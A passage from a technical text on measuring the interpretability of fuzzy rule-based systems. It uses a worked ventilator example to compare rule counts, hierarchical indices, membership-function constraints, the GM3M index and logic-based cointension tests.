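The fall would be the same even if splitting the rules changed the function. Suppose the controller instead picks the setting with the single strongest rule. At 29 degrees and 60 per cent humidity, the high-temperature rule in the original system gives FULL a strength of 0.45, against 0.44 for HALF, so the controller picks FULL. In the nine-rule version, the strongest rule for FULL reaches only 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the controller picks HALF. The counts are the same under both procedures, so they can't be used to tell whether splitting the rules changed the function.

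Someone who wants to measure readability could reply that this is how it should be, since nine rules take longer to read than five. That is a fair defence, but the difference depends on the layout as well. The nine rules also fit into a small table:

| | H LOW | H MEDIUM | H HIGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T LOW** | OFF | OFF | OFF |
| **T MEDIUM** | OFF | HALF | FULL |
| **T HIGH** | FULL | FULL | FULL |

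Many people would find this table easier to understand than the five sentences, even though it contains all nine rules. Counting 18 conditions makes sense for a list of sentences, where each rule repeats the names of its terms, but the table has only six headings.

Differences in how rules are written matter more when researchers use a count to compare programs that learn rules. If one program merges rules that differ only in their humidity condition and another does not, the first will look better even if both learned the same function. It is sensible to merge such rules in every system before counting. This removes the most obvious differences in wording, but the count is still a measure of length.

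### Systems built in layers

Leaving out conditions reduces the number of rules only if some variables are irrelevant in some situations. Another way to reduce it is to split the system into smaller ones. A first subsystem combines two inputs into an intermediate result, a second combines that result with a third input, and so on. With d inputs and k terms on every variable, including the intermediate ones, this takes d − 1 subsystems of k² rules each, or (d − 1) × k² rules in total. The total grows linearly with the number of inputs. For three terms and four inputs, it is 27 rules, compared with 81 in a single system.

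Razak, Halim and colleagues (2019), in *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in A Recommendation System*, used a hierarchical fuzzy system to advise students on whether to become web programmers. Its five inputs are the students' ratings of their own skills. Four layered subsystems needed 36 rules, compared with 243 for a single layer.

Nauck's index has no provision for layers, and this is the gap that Razak and colleagues set out to fill in 2017. Their extension first calculates the index of each subsystem and averages the results within each layer. It then takes a weighted sum over the layers. In a system with n layers, layer i has the weight

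2(n − i + 1) / (n(n + 1))

so two layers get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and three layers get 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weights add up to 1, and a system with only one layer keeps its original index. The first layer gets the largest weight because designers usually put the most influential inputs there.

Razak and colleagues tested the extension on a controller that balances a seesaw from four inputs. The single-layer version has 81 rules and 324 conditions, and its index is 0.011. They compared it with two layered versions, each made of three nine-rule subsystems. In the parallel version, two subsystems each process a pair of inputs and pass their results to the third. In the serial version, the subsystems form a chain. The subsystems have indices of 0.083, 0.083 and 0.194 in both versions, but the overall index is 0.120 for the parallel version and 0.102 for the serial version.

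This difference comes entirely from the layer weights. If every subsystem counted equally, both versions would score 0.120. Arguably, the last layer should get the most weight, because it produces the output people see. Razak and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the subsystems may be appropriate.

Averaging creates a bigger problem for the comparison with the single-layer system. Nauck's original index falls as the total number of conditions rises, but an average stays the same when a designer adds subsystems with the same score. A chain of ten subsystems that each score 0.083 would also score 0.083, even though it would have 90 rules instead of nine. If we apply Nauck's formula to all 27 layered seesaw rules at once, with their 54 conditions and seven final output terms, the index is 7/54 × 1/2, or about 0.065. The layered versions still score about six times as high as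 the single layer, compared with about eleven times for the parallel version under the extension.

Razak and colleagues also extended the Fuzzy index, which uses a small layered fuzzy system to rate other fuzzy systems. Its inputs are the number of rules, the total number of conditions, the average number of terms per input, and the numbers of rules with one condition, two conditions, and three or more. Unlike total rule length, it can therefore distinguish many short rules from a few long ones. The single-layer seesaw controller scores 0.241, the parallel version 0.530 and the serial version 0.512. The order is the same as with Nauck's index, but the parallel version now scores only about twice as much as the single layer. The three subsystems have identical values for all six inputs, yet one scores 0.605 and the other two score 0.493, so either something else enters the calculation or there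 is a mistake in the results.

Layered systems can't in general be equivalent in function to single-layer ones, although Razak and colleagues describe them that way. With three inputs, three terms per variable and three possible outputs, there are 3^27 ways to fill in a single-layer grid but only 3^18 ways to fill in the two grids of a layered system. For a given arrangement of the inputs, at most one in 19,683 single-layer systems has a layered equivalent. A designer who wants layers may have to accept a different function, and the interpretability index does not measure this difference.

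The intermediate results also need names. In the career adviser they are "comb_skill 1", "comb_skill 2" and "comb_skill 3", and each can be Weak, Medium or Good. The 2019 study presents these variables as extra information that makes the system more transparent. That seems optimistic, because a student who learns that comb_skill 2 is Medium still has to find out which answers were combined and what the combination is meant to represent. Layers can help a great deal when an intermediate result corresponds to something people already talk about, such as how stuffy a room feels, but the extended index gives the same score whether or not it does.

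Razak and colleagues (2017) left open whether people find more layers easier to interpret than more rules in a single layer, and they planned experiments with users. Soria, Razak and colleagues followed up in 2021 with *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, which drew on the views of experts who design fuzzy systems to develop a new index for layered ones. This gives the choices in the index a better foundation, although designers may not find the same things difficult as people who only use the systems.

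### Adding accuracy and stability

Margot and Luta (2021) address two other weaknesses of counting. A short rule base may predict badly, and an algorithm may produce very different rules from another sample of the same data. Their score applies to algorithms that learn rules or decision trees. These rules have sharp conditions, such as "temperature is above 24 degrees", but the same IF-THEN form as fuzzy rules. The score is a weighted sum of predictivity, stability and simplicity, each between 0 and 1 in practice.

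Predictivity is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error of a naive guess. The naive guess is the average of the observed outputs for numerical predictions and the most common class for classification. A model that makes half as many mistakes as the naive guess has a predictivity of 0.5.

To measure stability, Margot and Luta split the data at random into two halves, run the algorithm on each, and compare the two sets of rules R and R′:

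stability = 2 × (number of rules in both sets) / (number in R + number in R′)

If each half of the caretaker's records produced five rules and the two sets had four in common, stability would be 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. Learned thresholds are almost never exactly equal, so Margot and Luta first divide each variable into bins with equal shares of the data and treat thresholds in the same bin as equal. The analyst chooses the number of bins, and finer bins tend to produce fewer matches.

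This addresses, at least for the rules, Hüllermeier's complaint that learned fuzzy sets depend on a random sample. However, the comparison depends only on how the rules are written. Suppose half of the records produced the five-rule ventilator and the other half produced the nine-rule version. The two versions share the three rules for medium temperature, so stability would be 2 × 3/14 = 0.43, although both compute the same function. Margot and Luta recognise the general problem and suggest comparing the cases in which rules apply instead of the wording of the rules. Even this would not match "T is LOW" with the three narrower rules that replace it.

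An algorithm's simplicity score is the smallest total rule length in the comparison divided by the algorithm's own total. If only the two ventilators are compared, the five-rule version scores 1 and the nine-rule version scores 8/18 = 0.44. If a third algorithm produces a rule base with four conditions in total, their scores drop to 0.5 and 0.22, although neither version has changed. For this reason, Margot and Luta say that the score is meaningless outside a comparison. They suggest surveying people about the largest rule set they would be willing to use, which could provide a fixed reference point.

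Margot and Luta gave the three parts equal weight and compared five algorithms on six datasets with numerical outputs. SIRUS, an algorithm designed for stability, ranked first overall on all six. RuleFit was the most accurate on five of them but ranked last overall on all six, because it produced a great many rules that varied a lot between samples. Predictivity and simplicity had a rather weak correlation of −0.27, which Margot and Luta take as illustrating the familiar trade-off between them. In a smaller test with three classification algorithms, the correlation was −0.04.

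The classification results also show that a model can predict poorly and still score well when accuracy is only one part of a sum. On a task of grading white wines, a decision-tree algorithm called CART had a predictivity of 0.13, barely better than always choosing the most common grade, but its interpretability score was 0.71 because its rules were stable and short. A model with a single rule that always predicts the most common grade could get 0 for predictivity and 1 for each of the other parts, or 0.67 overall, which is higher than the 0.59 scored by RIPPER, another algorithm in the test. Margot and Luta warn that the other parts may not be worth looking at when accuracy is poor, and a minimum level of accuracy would enforce this better than a weight.

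With other weights, the ranking can change completely. On one set of data, about the performance of computers, the algorithms have these scores (the last column is a recalculation with a weight of 0.6 for predictivity and 0.2 for each of the others):

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
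| Node Harvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

With the new weights, SIRUS falls from first place to last, and RuleFit rises from last to a three-way tie for first. SIRUS stays first on the other five datasets, so its success doesn't depend entirely on weighting the parts equally. Margot and Luta also tried giving less weight to the parts that varied more, and got very similar results. They leave the choice of weights to the analyst and call for further work on matching them to the analyst's goals. Publishing the three parts separately would at least let readers apply their own weights.

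## Measuring the fuzzy sets

When a program moves a fuzzy set to fit a system to data, the number of rules and the total rule length stay the same. Of the count-based measures, only Nauck's index can change, because it includes a coverage factor. Researchers have to examine the membership functions to find out whether the sets still match their linguistic labels.

Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms were becoming popular ways to tune fuzzy systems when Valente de Oliveira (1999) observed, in *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization*, that such tuning generally leaves a system without an interpretation in words. In *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling*, published the same year, he listed properties that membership functions should have and introduced constraints that make a tuning program respect them. Other researchers added their own constraints. Mencar and Fanelli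 (2008) surveyed them all in *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation* and found no agreement on which ones to adopt.

### Constraints on a single set

A fuzzy set A is normal if A(x) = 1 for at least one value x. A word such as MEDIUM should have at least one perfect example, and most readers would be puzzled by a scale on which no temperature is more than 0.7 medium. Mencar (2009), in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Information Granules*, adds that normality prevents paradoxes about the empty set. Under a common definition of inclusion, a set whose highest grade is 0.7 is included in the empty set to degree 0.3, as if the word partly referred to nothing. Mencar makes an exception for scales with no upper limit. No distance is a perfect example of "distant", so membership may approach 1 without reaching it.

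A fuzzy set A is convex if, for any three values x < y < z, A(y) is at least as large as the smaller of A(x) and A(z). If 10 and 30 degrees both have membership 0.5 in "medium", every temperature between them must have membership of at least 0.5. Alonso Moral, Castiello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretability Constraints and Criteria for Fuzzy Systems* that the name is a little misleading, because the curve of A is often not a convex function. Some ordinary words break the rule. Mencar's example is "mealtime", which covers breakfast, lunch and dinner but not the hours between them. He regards such words as compounds of simpler concepts.

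A fuzzy set A is continuous if its membership curve has no jumps. Most of the concepts these sets represent come from perception, and a room doesn't suddenly feel hot when the thermometer goes from 24.9 to 25.0 degrees. An ordinary set with a sharp boundary at 25 degrees would not be continuous.

The ventilator's triangles meet all three conditions, but so do many other shapes, and researchers disagree about which shape suits which word. Mencar thinks a bell curve may fit "hot" better than a trapezoid, because a trapezoid's flat top makes all temperatures beyond some threshold equally hot. Pota and Esposito (2015), in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, prefer flat tops. They argue that sets with a single peak treat the whole scale as uncertain, including values that nobody would dispute. In their view, a peak suits a phrase such as "around 37 °C" and a plateau suits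 "high temperature". Plateaus can also reduce the number of terms needed. In one of their examples, the output stays level over parts of the scale, and modelling it takes six triangular sets but only three trapezoidal ones, with four adjustable parameters either way. Ordinary usage seems to support their view, since few people would say a room at 38 degrees is not fully hot just because 40 is hotter.

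### Coverage and distinguishability

The remaining constraints apply to all the terms on a variable together. Coverage requires that every value x has a grade of at least α in at least one term. A weak version accepts any grade above zero, but Mencar recommends α = 0.5. Suppose a scale has only the terms COLD and HOT, and 20 degrees has a grade of 0.2 in each. Then "not cold" and "not hot" both have a grade of 0.8, and the system can only describe the temperature with these negations because it has no term for "warm". A gap in coverage can also be a symptom of overfitting, where the program has adapted the sets too closely to one sample of data.

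Distinguishability requires terms with different names to refer to clearly different values. A designer can express this as an upper limit on how much two sets have in common, and there are two usual ways to calculate that. One divides the area of the overlap by the area of the union:

similarity(A, B) = area under min(A, B) / area under max(A, B)

Identical sets have a similarity of 1 and sets that don't overlap have a similarity of 0, so low scores are better. The overlap of LOW and MEDIUM temperature is a triangle with a base of 20 degrees and a height of 0.5, so its area is 5. LOW has an area of 10 and MEDIUM has an area of 20, so the area of their union is 10 + 20 − 5 = 25, and their similarity is 5/25 = 0.20.

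The other measure, possibility, is the highest point of the overlap:

possibility(A, B) = the maximum over x of min(A(x), B(x))

It is the greatest degree to which a single temperature can be both low and medium. The two sets cross at 10 degrees, where both grades are 0.5, so the possibility is 0.50. For triangles, a program can calculate it directly from the corners. If the left-hand set falls from a peak at p to a foot at c, and the right-hand set rises from a foot at a to a peak at q, the height of the crossing is

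(c − a) / ((c − p) + (q − a))

which for LOW and MEDIUM is 20/(20 + 20). Similarity generally takes more computation, because it involves whole areas. Mencar, Castellano and Fanelli (2007), in *Distinguishability quantification of fuzzy sets*, showed that possibility is a valid substitute under mild conditions, which interpretable systems usually meet. They also showed that procedures that minimise possibility reduce similarity as well.

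The two measures can still differ sharply for unusual pairs. Suppose the temperature scale also has a narrow term AROUND 20, a triangle from 18 to 22 degrees. It lies inside MEDIUM, so the similarity of the two is only 2/20 = 0.10, which suggests that they are easy to tell apart. But their possibility is 1, because 20 degrees belongs fully to both. This doesn't happen on an ordinary scale from LOW to HIGH, where no term lies inside another.

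Possibility also shows why coverage and distinguishability conflict. Between the peaks of two neighbouring triangles, the larger of the two grades is lowest where the sets cross. The height of that crossing is both the minimum coverage and the possibility, so raising it improves coverage but makes the sets less distinguishable. If a designer demands coverage of at least 0.5 and a possibility of at most 0.5, the sets must cross at exactly 0.5. Alonso and colleagues report that designers usually settle the conflict by fixing the height of the crossing, most often at 0.5.

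### Order, sums and special values

Terms should also come in the right order. In Mencar's version of this condition, A comes before B if there is a point t below which A has the higher grade and above which B does. Bell curves of different widths violate this. For example, if LOW is centred on 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and MEDIUM on 20 with a standard deviation of 5, MEDIUM overtakes LOW at about 17 degrees, but LOW is higher again above 30. At 35 degrees, LOW has a grade of 0.04 and MEDIUM 0.01, so a hot room counts as more low than medium. Some researchers have proposed a weaker condition that accepts such pairs, but Pota and Esposito object that scales satisfying only this condition are often hard to interpret. With grades this small, the violation probably matters little to a reader, although it might matter more if HIGH did not cover those temperatures.

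The requirement that all grades add up to 1 at every value is more controversial. Pota and Esposito consider it very useful because it ensures both coverage and distinguishability. When no more than two sets overlap anywhere, the larger grade is at least 0.5 and the smaller is at most 0.5, so the scale has 0.5-coverage and no possibility exceeds 0.5. With three overlapping sets, 0.5-coverage is no longer guaranteed, because each grade could be a third. Mencar would drop the requirement from the list of interpretability constraints because he sees a technical rationale for it but no justification in terms of interpretability.

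The sum of the grades affects what a rule means when the rule leaves out a variable, even though Mencar is right that readers don't add up grades. A reader will take "IF T is LOW THEN ventilation is OFF" to mean that humidity makes no difference in a cold room. Splitting this rule into three, one for each humidity term, left the ventilator's behaviour unchanged only because the humidity grades add up to 1 and the controller multiplied grades and added up rule strengths. If the humidity grades added up to 1.6 at some humidity, the three rules together would have more weight than the single rule, although a reader would take them to mean the same thing.

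Some values should have a term of their own. Mencar recommends that the two ends of a scale be perfect examples of the outermost terms. Otherwise the smallest value on the scale could be less "small" than a slightly larger one. Other special values, such as 37 °C on a scale of body temperature, depend on the application. Valente de Oliveira's list includes a term for zero, which in a controller like Assilian's means that the engine is exactly on target.

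The last constraint is a small number of terms, which researchers justify by the limits of short-term memory. They can also use the data to help choose the number. In earlier work, Pota and Esposito accepted an extra term only if it reduced the error by more than 10 per cent.

### Moving MEDIUM to 8 degrees

Suppose a program fits the ventilator's sets to a caretaker's records and moves the peak of MEDIUM temperature from 20 degrees to 8. The feet of MEDIUM stay at 0 and 40, and LOW and HIGH do not change. The rules still contain the same words, so a reader cannot tell from them that MEDIUM has changed.

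LOW and MEDIUM now cross at a height of 20/(20 + 8) = 0.71, which is their new possibility. The area of their overlap grows from 5 to 7.1 and the area of their union shrinks to 22.9, so their similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.31. At 8 degrees, LOW still has a membership grade of 0.6 and MEDIUM has a grade of 1, for a total of 1.6.

The same move has the opposite effect on the warm side. MEDIUM and HIGH now cross at only 20/(32 + 20) = 0.38, so they are easier to tell apart than before, but no term reaches a grade of 0.5 between 24 and 30 degrees. At 20 degrees, where MEDIUM used to have a grade of 1, its grade is now 0.625 and the other two terms have a grade of 0. The terms overlap too much at the cold end of the scale and too little at the warm end. An average over both pairs of neighbours would partly hide this, which is a good reason to report the worst pair.

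The ventilator's behaviour changes too. At 8 degrees and 60 per cent humidity, adding up the original rule strengths gives OFF 0.6 and HALF 0.32, so the ventilator stays off. With the tuned set, HALF has the highest total, 0.8, so the ventilator runs at HALF. Despite these changes, the fuzzy sets still meet several constraints. There are still three of them, all normal, convex and continuous, and they are in the right order.

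### Distance from an accepted starting point

The measures so far are absolute, meaning that they depend only on the current sets. Relative measures also depend on a starting point that a user has accepted. Gacto and colleagues trace them to their own group's index, GM3M (the geometric mean of three metrics). Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera designed it for triangular sets, but *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability* (2010) also explains how to adapt it to other shapes.

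The index depends on limits to how far tuning may move the feet and peak of each triangle. Each foot may move up to half its distance from the peak, in either direction, and the peak may move up to halfway towards either foot. The peak of MEDIUM starts at 20 degrees, so it may move anywhere between 10 and 30, which rules out the move to 8.

If a′, b′ and c′ are the corners after tuning, the three terms are:

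- Displacement: δ = 1 − |b − b′| / I, where I is half the width of the range within which the peak may move.
- Shape: γ compares the ratio of the left side to the right side, r = (b − a)/(c − b), before and after tuning. It is the smaller of the two ratios divided by the larger.
- Area: ρ is the smaller of the areas before and after tuning, divided by the larger.

For each term, the index uses the worst value found in any fuzzy set of the system, and then takes the geometric mean:

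GM3M = (δ × γ × ρ)^(1/3)

The index lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that none of the sets has changed. Because the terms are multiplied together, one very low term makes the index low. A peak at the limit of its range has δ = 0, which makes the index 0 even if shape and area are perfect. An ordinary average of the three terms would still be 0.67.

All three terms are necessary because each detects changes that the other two miss. Sliding MEDIUM five degrees to the right without changing its shape affects only δ. Narrowing it symmetrically around 20 affects only ρ. Moving both feet five degrees to the right while keeping the peak at 20 affects only γ.

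An earlier example moved MEDIUM's peak to 27 degrees, stretched LOW and narrowed HIGH, so that all grades still added up to 1. Here the peak has used up 7 of its 10 degrees, so δ = 0.3. MEDIUM's sides were equal and are now 27 and 13 degrees long, so γ = 13/27 = 0.48. HIGH has changed most in area, from 10 to 6.5, so ρ = 0.65. GM3M is the cube root of 0.3 × 0.48 × 0.65, or 0.45. (LOW and HIGH are half-triangles with only one side, so the shape term covers MEDIUM alone.)

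The table compares several ways of tuning the temperature scale. Coverage is the lowest membership value of the best-fitting term at any point on the scale, and possibility is the higher of the scores for the two pairs of neighbouring terms.

| Change to MEDIUM | Coverage | Possibility | GM3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Peak at 15, feet fixed | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Peak at 20, feet at 10 and 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
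| Peak at 27, LOW and HIGH adjusted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Peak at 8, feet fixed | 0.38 | 0.71 | outside the limits |

The scale with its peak at 27 is as good as the original on both absolute measures but has the lowest GM3M of the three permitted changes. The narrowed MEDIUM has the highest GM3M of the three, even though it leaves the worst gaps. Absolute and relative measures measure different properties, so a designer who uses only one kind can miss a serious problem.

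Gacto and colleagues tested GM3M on nine real-world regression problems. They started from evenly spaced triangular sets, with five terms per variable in problems with fewer than nine variables and three terms in the others, and used a standard algorithm to learn the initial rules. One program then tuned the sets for accuracy alone, and another searched for systems that combined low error with a high GM3M. They ran each program 30 times per problem, with different data splits and random seeds.

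The second program produced a range of systems for each problem. The most accurate of these had significantly lower errors on new data than the systems tuned for accuracy alone, and a higher GM3M. In one example, the system with the highest GM3M, close to 1, still had a test error about 37 per cent below that of the untuned rules. A further version, which also removed rules and used the number of rules as a third objective, did best of all the tuning methods on both error and GM3M.

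Gacto and colleagues argue that the extra goal improved accuracy because tuning has a very complex search space, and keeping a variety of solutions helps the program explore it. This is plausible, but the programs also differed in their search settings, including the number of candidates they kept, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the index. They do show that accuracy can improve greatly without moving the sets very far.

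The experiments provide less evidence about interpretability, because nobody read the resulting systems. Gacto and colleagues say the initial sets should come from an expert if possible, but they used evenly spaced ones to demonstrate the method. A high GM3M in these experiments therefore means the sets stayed close to even spacing. If the starting sets don't match a reader's concepts, tuning could improve the match and still lower the score.

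### Scales that should move

Designers sometimes shift the fuzzy sets deliberately to suit a new setting, which researchers call context adaptation. For example, rules written for living rooms might be useful in a greenhouse, where 30 degrees is normal, but the terms would have to shift upwards. GM3M would penalise this shift even though it is intended.

Botta and colleagues proposed an index for this situation in 2009. Alonso and colleagues describe it as based on fuzzy ordering relations, which express the degree to which one set comes before another. Botta and colleagues' evolutionary program uses both this index and the system's error, so that the adapted sets stay in order and remain distinguishable. Because the index doesn't use the sets' original positions, the 2011 survey by Gacto and colleagues lists it among the absolute measures.

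Treating order as a matter of degree can separate negligible violations of the order from serious ones. The two bell curves described above fail the strict condition, but on the warm side LOW never exceeds MEDIUM by more than about 0.04. In the earlier example of a narrow LOW and a very wide MEDIUM, a room at 5 degrees was 0.5 medium and not low at all. A strict test simply rejects both pairs. A graded test also gives a search program some indication of whether it is getting closer to a well-ordered scale.

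However, the greenhouse's fuzzy sets must be in the right places as well as in the right order. An ordering index can't determine whether HIGH should now start at 25 degrees or at 35. Minimizing the error on the data may settle this indirectly, but it only finds the position that predicts best.

### Well-formed scales with the wrong meaning

A scale can satisfy every general constraint even if its words don't match how any reader would use them. Normality, convexity, continuity, coverage, possibility, order and the sum of the grades depend only on the grades and the order of the temperatures. If a program stretches one part of the temperature axis and compresses another, keeping the ends in place, each combination of grades moves to a different temperature, and every condition that held before still holds.

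The peak of MEDIUM could therefore move to 39 degrees, as long as LOW stretched and HIGH shrank to match. Neighbouring sets would still cross at 0.5, and the grades would still add up to 1. But a room at 38 degrees would be medium to degree 0.97 and not high at all. The similarity of LOW and MEDIUM would rise from 0.20 to 0.33, because it depends on area. That is about the same as in the example with the peak at 8 degrees, so it doesn't show that the word HIGH has become almost useless. Only a requirement about a particular temperature inside the scale, such as making 20 degrees a perfect example of MEDIUM, would rule this out, and someone would have to know which temperature to choose.

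Gacto and colleagues note that researchers widely regard strong partitions with evenly spaced fuzzy sets as highly transparent. Pota and Esposito argue that even spacing shouldn't be compulsory. They compare requiring it to assuming equal numbers of tall, medium and short people, which may be false and doesn't make the words any clearer.

The ventilator's original scale is evenly spaced and passes every test, but it can still mislead a caretaker. Suppose she starts to consider the temperature HIGH at 20 degrees, as the system does, but considers it fully HIGH from 30 degrees. At 29 degrees and 50 per cent humidity, she considers the temperature HIGH to degree 0.9 and expects full power. The system's grades are 0.45 for HIGH and 0.55 for MEDIUM, so the ventilator runs at half power.

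The area ratio can measure this disagreement if it compares the system's HIGH with the caretaker's instead of with another term. Her set has an area of 15 and contains all of the system's set, which has an area of 10, so the similarity is 0.67. A high score is good in this comparison because the two sets should have the same meaning. If MEDIUM's peak were at 39 degrees, the system's HIGH would have an area of only 0.5 and a similarity to hers of 0.03.

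This measures cointension for a single word, but it requires her membership function, which the system doesn't contain. Valente de Oliveira hoped that constraints would remove the need to interpret membership functions subjectively. Constraints can rule out shapes that would be hard to name, but someone still has to check that the names are right. Mencar, who catalogued many of the constraints, writes that interpretability is "not a mathematical property" and says their usefulness depends on first deciding who the user is and what the model is for.

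## Measuring how the rules work together

A caretaker can understand every fuzzy set and every rule of the ventilator and still predict the wrong setting. At 24 degrees and 70 per cent humidity, both readings are mostly MEDIUM, so she would apply the rule for medium temperature and humidity and expect half power. That rule is the strongest, but if the controller adds up the rule strengths for each setting, FULL comes out ahead, 0.52 to 0.48. None of the rules is wrong and she read them correctly, but she misjudged how the controller combines them, which the rules don't specify.

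If every combination of temperature and humidity is equally likely, the strongest rule and the vote give different settings for about 3 per cent of inputs. In the nine-rule version they differ for about 9 per cent, although the vote gives the same settings in both versions. A reader who always relies on the strongest rule would therefore be wrong about three times as often with the nine-rule version.

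### Consistency, completeness and locality

Gacto and colleagues define consistency as the absence of contradictory rules. The easiest contradictions to find are between rules with the same IF part and different THEN parts, but rules can also contradict each other when their conditions share no words. If the rule "IF H is HIGH THEN ventilation is FULL" were added to the ventilator, then at 0 degrees and 100 per cent humidity it would fire fully for FULL while the low-temperature rule fired fully for OFF. The original five rules contain no such pair, because no temperature is fully LOW and fully MEDIUM at once.

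Rules that fire partly can conflict even when their wording is consistent. In *FINGRAMS*, Pancho, Alonso and colleagues (2013) call a case ambiguous if two classes get almost the same support, because a slight change in the input could then change the answer. They consider such ambiguity undesirable even when the answer is right. The caretaker's reading is ambiguous in this way. If the humidity dropped from 70 per cent to 68, HALF would win the vote by 0.51 to 0.49.

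Pancho and colleagues take a different view of overlapping rules when the output is a quantity, because two rules may each give a wrong value while their weighted average is right. Much of the accuracy of fuzzy systems comes from this interpolation. A single rule that gave the right value would be easier to understand, but a system made of such rules might need a huge number of them.

Completeness requires that at least one rule fires with more than some minimum strength at every input. Alonso and colleagues give 0.5 as the usual minimum, and argue that it is hard to justify an output by pointing to rules that barely apply. (Completeness is unrelated to "complete rules", which use every input variable.) The ventilator's rules fall short of this minimum when "and" is computed as a product. At 26.7 degrees and 75 per cent humidity, the rule for HALF and both relevant rules for FULL each have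 a strength of one third. In the nine-rule version, the strength of the strongest rule can drop to 0.25.

Good coverage on each variable does not guarantee completeness. If each input's partition has 0.5-coverage and "and" is computed as a product, the firing strength of the strongest rule in a full grid with d inputs can fall to 0.5^d, which is about 0.03 for five inputs. With the minimum instead, it never falls below 0.5. Designers comparing completeness scores should therefore check which operator each system uses.

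Locality requires each rule to have its own region, where it mainly determines the output. Alonso and colleagues allow moderate overlap so the system can move smoothly from one rule to the next. In the ventilator, all strengths add up to 1, which makes locality easy to check. One rule has more than half of the total strength at about 81 per cent of inputs, compared with 61 per cent in the nine-rule version. At these inputs, the other rules together can't outweigh the strongest rule, so the vote must agree with it, and the caretaker can be misled only at the remaining inputs.

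### How many rules fire at once

A simpler measure is the average number of rules that fire at an input. Alonso and colleagues want it as small as possible. In the ventilator, three rules fire at almost every input: the one for low or high temperature and two of the three for medium temperature. In the nine-rule version, four fire, because each reading usually belongs to two terms and every pair of terms has its own rule. The number doubles with each added input, which makes large grids very hard to follow. With five inputs and three terms on each, 32 of the 243 rules fire at almost every input.

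Some of these rules may have almost no effect, so Pancho and colleagues count a rule only if its strength is at least 0.1. With this threshold, and all inputs equally likely, an average of 2.24 rules count for the five-rule ventilator and 2.68 for the nine-rule version. In practice, researchers average over the cases in a dataset, so the same rules can score differently in two buildings. If a room is nearly always close to 20 degrees and 50 per cent humidity, one rule largely determines the output there.

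The number of firing rules measures how much a reader has to combine, but not whether the reader can predict the result. For example, the result is easy to predict when three rules fire and all of them prescribe FULL.

### Testing rules with the laws of logic

Fuzzy rules look like statements in logic, so readers probably draw conclusions from them as if they were. Suppose three rules turn the ventilator off in a cold room, one each for low, medium and high humidity. A reader will conclude that the ventilator stays off whenever the room is cold. To make such conclusions reliable, Alonso and colleagues require fuzzy rules to obey basic laws of logic, a requirement they call the "logical view".

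Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, turned the requirement into a test of cointension. It is difficult to find out exactly what the words mean to a reader, so they assume only that this meaning obeys the laws of logic. The test has four steps:

1. Treat each condition as a proposition that is either true or false, and join the rules for each class with "or".
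2. Simplify the result using laws that preserve truth.
3. Turn the simplified propositions back into fuzzy rules with the original fuzzy sets.
4. Compare the performance of the original and simplified systems.

If the two perform similarly, the laws hold well enough for a reader to rely on them, and Mencar and colleagues call the system interpretable from the viewpoint of cointension.

In the nine-rule ventilator, the rules for a cold room become

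(T LOW and H LOW) or (T LOW and H MEDIUM) or (T LOW and H HIGH)

which simplifies to "T LOW and (H LOW or H MEDIUM or H HIGH)". Humidity must be one of the three, so only "T LOW" remains. The same steps work for a hot room, and the result is the five-rule version. With the vote, the two systems behave identically and the ventilator passes. If the controller picks the strongest rule instead, they disagree at about 6 per cent of inputs. Unlike rule counts, the test can therefore give different results for the same rules under different inference procedures.

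The laws also permit a less obvious change. The ventilator runs at full power if T is HIGH, or if T is MEDIUM and H is HIGH. Replacing "T is MEDIUM" with "T is not LOW" makes no logical difference, because the first condition already covers hot rooms, but it does affect the fuzzy system. At 25.6 degrees and 64 per cent humidity, the original rules give HALF 0.52 and FULL 0.48. The change raises FULL to 0.56, so the ventilator switches to full power. This happens because a room that is partly hot and partly humid now counts towards both rules for FULL, and the vote adds the two contributions.

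A different formula for "or" would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose "humid" and "not humid" are each true of a room to degree 0.5. Logic requires "humid or humid" to have the same degree as "humid", which is 0.5, but it requires "humid or not humid" to have degree 1. Both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5, so any formula that uses only the degrees must give them the same value. Taking the larger degree gives 0.5 for both, and adding the degrees gives 1 for both. Every fuzzy system breaks some law of logic, and the test can only determine whether this matters much in practice.

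Mencar and colleagues applied the test to existing classifiers that different learning methods had produced from a benchmark dataset. Some failed, even though their structure looked interpretable. In *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar applied the test to structurally simple classifiers that predict the course of immunoglobulin A nephropathy, a kidney disease. They valued the test because it takes the whole inference procedure into account.

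Accurate systems can pass the test. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension*, combined a program that extracts rules from data with Espresso, a fast program for simplifying logical propositions. They report good accuracy, high cointension and rules simple enough to read. Gersnoviez and Batunore (2021), in *Rule simplification method based on covering indexes for fuzzy classifiers*, extended another method from logic design, the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, to merge many small fuzzy rules into a few compound ones. They also studied how membership functions and operators influence the simplification, and found that in some cases they have no effect.

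A failed test means that someone who draws valid conclusions from the rules may be wrong about the system. A pass is much weaker evidence of understanding, because the test checks how words combine but not whether each word refers to what the reader thinks. Swapping the labels LOW and HIGH, for instance, would not change the result.

Comparing overall performance can also hide differences. Two classifiers that are each right in 90 per cent of cases may disagree in up to 20 per cent of cases if they err on different ones. Comparing their answers case by case would be stricter.

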